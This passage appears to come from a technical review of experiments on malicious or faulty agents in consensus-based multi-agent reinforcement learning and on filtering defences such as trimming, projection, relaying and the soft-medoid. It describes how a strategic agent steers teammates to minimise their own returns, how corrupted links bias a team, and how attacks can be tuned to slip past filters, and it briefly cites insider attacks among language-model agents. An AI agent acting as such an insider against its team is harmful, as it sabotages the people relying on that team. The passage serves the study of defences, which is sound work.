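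The length of training is also consistent with the theory. In this network, averaging alone closes 99% of the gap between the other agents' parameters and the malicious agent's in about 20 rounds, so 200 episodes would have been enough even with only one round of averaging per episode.

The experiment is weaker evidence that agent 1 steered the others. They may have learned nothing useful, and agents that wander aimlessly would also miss their targets. To show steering, an attack must make the cooperative agents do something they would not do by chance.

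### Evidence of steering

The November 2021 follow-up by Figura and colleagues comes closer to such a test. Five agents communicated over a directed graph, in which one agent can send information to another without receiving any back. The team was either fully cooperative or contained one greedy, faulty or strategic agent. Figura and colleagues trained each team without trimming ($H=0$) and with it ($H=1$), for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, with five random seeds.

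The faulty agent is a useful control because its constant parameters don't represent any agent's reward. If the team does badly with it, that shows only that foreign parameters disrupt learning. The greedy agent in the first experiment could have harmed the team through the same disruption.

The strategic agent provides the stronger evidence of steering. It broadcasts estimates trained on the negative of the cooperative agents' mean reward, and without trimming, the cooperative agents learned to minimise their own returns. Disruption alone would not produce this. On the 6×6 grid, for example, an aimless agent is about 3.9 cells from its target on average, while an agent that goes to the farthest corner is 8 cells away. Agents would settle in that corner only if their updates favoured distance from the target. With trimming ($H=1$), the attack no longer made the cooperative agents minimise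 their returns.

The strategic agent influences its teammates through the same channel as the original attacker, so the experiment supports the claim that neural-network actors will pursue whatever objective a stubborn agent broadcasts.

A revised version of the experiment, published in 2024, tested the greedy agent more directly, using a 10×10 grid, new random targets in every episode and a complete network. Without trimming, the cooperative agents overestimated the team-average reward and ended up maximising the greedy agent's objective. Theorem 1 predicts an error in this direction. A greedy agent that has learned to reach its target loses few points, so its reward model predicts small losses, and the other agents adopt that prediction while they are still far from their own targets. With trimming ($H=1$), the cooperative agents' estimates were more accurate and the team's return was higher.

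The 2024 version also tested two filters, both with $H=1$, against a strategic agent. When the agents trimmed each parameter separately, they overestimated the team's reward and failed to learn a good policy. With the projection method, their reward estimates and policy were both better. The weakness in the small linear example therefore also appears in neural networks. The projection method's advantage probably comes from the output layer, the only layer where the two methods differ.

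#### Whether the five-agent network is robust enough

The 2024 version uses a complete network, which is 3-robust. Trimming requires this level of robustness when there is one adversary. In a directed graph, only incoming links count toward robustness, and a team of five can lose very few of them and still be 3-robust.

When one agent is compared with the other four, each of the four has at most one neighbour outside its group, so the single agent must receive from at least three others. Every agent can therefore lack at most one incoming link. When any two agents are compared with the other three, each of the three has at most two neighbours outside its group, so at least one of the pair must receive from all three. If both agents in the pair lack an incoming link, one of them must therefore lack the link from the other.

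At most three agents can lack a link under this rule, because four agents form six pairs and their four missing links could satisfy the rule for only four of them. A 3-robust directed network of five agents therefore needs at least 17 of the 20 possible links. If every agent hears only three of its four teammates, the network has 15 links and is not 3-robust.

Figura and colleagues specify their directed graph with a drawing. If it has fewer than 17 arrows, their theorems do not cover their results with $H=1$. Those results would not confirm the theorems, but they would still be evidence that trimming works, because robustness is a sufficient condition and trimming can work without it.

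### Ten agents with corrupted links

In September 2026, Lee and Panagou tested their relay method on a larger team of ten simulated agents, which had to form a circle around a landmark. At every step, an assignment algorithm gave each agent a place on the circle to minimize the total distance between agents and their places, and each agent lost points in proportion to its own distance. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 35 steps, with five seeds. The agents used neural networks with one hidden layer.

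The attacker corrupted one or two links of agent 1 by adding a positive offset to the parameters in transit. The offset depended on the typical size of the parameters and never exceeded 1. The network had three hubs when one link was corrupted and five when two were. Agents swapped places in the network every 20 episodes, but the number of hubs stayed the same. These networks met the robustness condition for trimming.

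Lee and Panagou compared the original algorithm without an attack to four methods under attack: the original algorithm, separate trimming, the projection method and relaying. Relaying matched the attack-free reward level with both one and two corrupted links. The other three methods ended up visibly lower. They report these results only as curves.

One corrupted link out of 24 can harm the whole team because its offset always pushes in the same direction. Suppose the agents estimate one constant reward, use Metropolis weights and take one local step of size 0.01 per round. Every link involves a hub with nine neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/10. If one message per round carries an offset of $b$, it raises one agent's estimate by $b/10$ and the team's mean by $b/100$. The local steps remove only 1% of the mean's error per round, so the error grows until it is about as large as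 $b$.

This attacker has no objective for the team to adopt, so the unfiltered result shows disruption, not steering. Relaying was also tested only against the corrupted links it was designed for, not against a malicious team member.

The comparison also puts trimming at a disadvantage. With three hubs, an agent that isn't a hub receives values from only three others, and with $H=1$ it may discard two of them. With five hubs and $H=2$, it may discard four of five. Relaying gives the same agent the estimates of all nine teammates. Some of trimming's shortfall may come from discarding honest information. Lee and Panagou don't include runs of the trimming methods without an attack, which would have separated this loss from the attacker's effect.

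### Q-learning with one corrupted link

Lee and Panagou's Q-learning experiment, published in April 2026, shows more clearly how trimming can cause errors. Ten robots must complete six tasks in order. Each task needs two robots, and the team learns which pair to send. The costs are random numbers between 0 and 50 that stay fixed during training, and the chance of completing a task also depends on the pair. The network has seven hubs and 42 of the 45 possible links, which makes it more robust than trimming requires with one adversary.

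In each communication round, the attacker picked one link at random and sent a value of 10,000 over it. The agents' own estimates started between 0 and 50. The learned choices were:

| Task | Best pair, learned without an attack | Pair learned with trimming | Pair learned with relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 |
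| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 6 | 1 and 4 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 9 | 1 and 5 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 9 | 3 and 4 |

With trimming, the team chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks. The forged value can't have entered the averages, because 10,000 is always the highest value an agent receives and trimming discards it. Trimming probably caused the errors by also discarding honest values. Only robots in the chosen pair have a cost, so at least eight of the ten record a cost of zero. An agent that doesn't receive the forged value discards the highest honest one, which may well come from a robot with a nonzero cost.

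This is close to a worst case for trimming, because one or two members hold most of the information the team needs. Trimming would probably do better in a task where all the robots shared the costs more evenly. Lee and Panagou also don't report how much higher the wrong pairs' costs were, and choosing a pair with almost the same cost as the right one would hardly matter in practice.

### Attacks designed for a particular filter

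In most of these experiments, the adversary doesn't adapt to the filter. The filter easily discards a value of 10,000, and a greedy agent broadcasts its real estimates whether or not they get trimmed. A more careful attacker would send values just inside the range of the honest agents' values. Bhowmick and colleagues tested attacks adapted this way, but on agents in separate environments.

Eight agents learned to control either a simulated two-legged runner or an inverted pendulum. To harm agent 0, the attacker changed the parameters that agent 6 sent. Bhowmick and colleagues designed one attack for agents that average and another for agents that take the median of each parameter. Each method performed poorly under the attack designed for it, but the attack on averaging was stronger. The medoid also performed worse under attack. The soft-medoid gave the highest rewards with and without an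 attack.

That ranking doesn't show that the soft-medoid is the safest filter, because neither attack was designed to defeat it. Bhowmick and colleagues list attacks tailored to the medoid and soft-medoid as future work.

Their network also limits what any filter could do. Four of the eight agents have only one neighbour, so each combines two parameter vectors, its own and the neighbour's. The median of two numbers is their average. The soft-medoid of two vectors is also their average, because the two are equally far from each other. For these four agents, the median, the soft-medoid and the plain average are therefore the same method. The methods differ for the target, agent 0, which has two neighbours, but the experiment is a poor guide to denser networks.

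### How far the results carry

There is good evidence that one stubborn agent can ruin an unprotected team's learning. This follows from the theory, and the simulated harm is large enough to detect with five seeds. If an attack made no difference, the chance that all five attacked runs would score below all five unattacked ones would be 1 in 252. Five seeds are much less useful for ranking defences with similar results, especially when a paper gives only curves and no numerical tables.

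The longer experiments are also slow to repeat. In the 2024 version, each episode took about 7.9 seconds, so one run of 10,000 episodes took about 22 hours.

The later simulations differ from the setting of the theorems by using neural networks and fixed step sizes. In theory, fixed step sizes hardly weaken a malicious agent in a team of five but can weaken one considerably in a large team. None of these experiments has more than ten agents, so they test the attack only at team sizes where in theory it should be strong.

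The 2024 version also trained partly on stored experience from earlier policies. The stability proof for the critic doesn't cover this kind of training, so a good result there is evidence about the implementation but doesn't test the proof.

The defenders also have the advantage of knowing how many attacks to expect. Figura and colleagues use $H=1$ against one adversary, and Lee and Panagou match their network and threshold to the number of corrupted links. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) warns that a poor estimate of the number of malicious robots can degrade performance or prevent consensus entirely, and that large robot teams may lack the dense links that trimming needs. That paper studies agreement among robots, not reinforcement learning, and belongs to a line of work that judges a robot's trustworthiness partly from physical signals.

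Few independent tests exist. Figura has published code for both the 2021 attack and the projection method. Lee and Panagou tested the projection method, following its authors' implementation, and found that performance stayed below the attack-free level. Their result is less favourable than the 2024 result, but their test isn't a replication because it used a different task, network and attack. They cite the 2021 attack but don't repeat it.

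Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* that a disruptive insider also makes agreement less frequent among language-model agents, which exchange text instead of averaging parameters.

All the experiments on consensus-based reinforcement learning described above, from 2021 to September 2026, used simulations. With physical robots, messages would also be lost or delayed, and agents would observe the shared state imperfectly. These problems could weaken the attack by interrupting the malicious agent's broadcasts, but they would also make the attack harder to detect.
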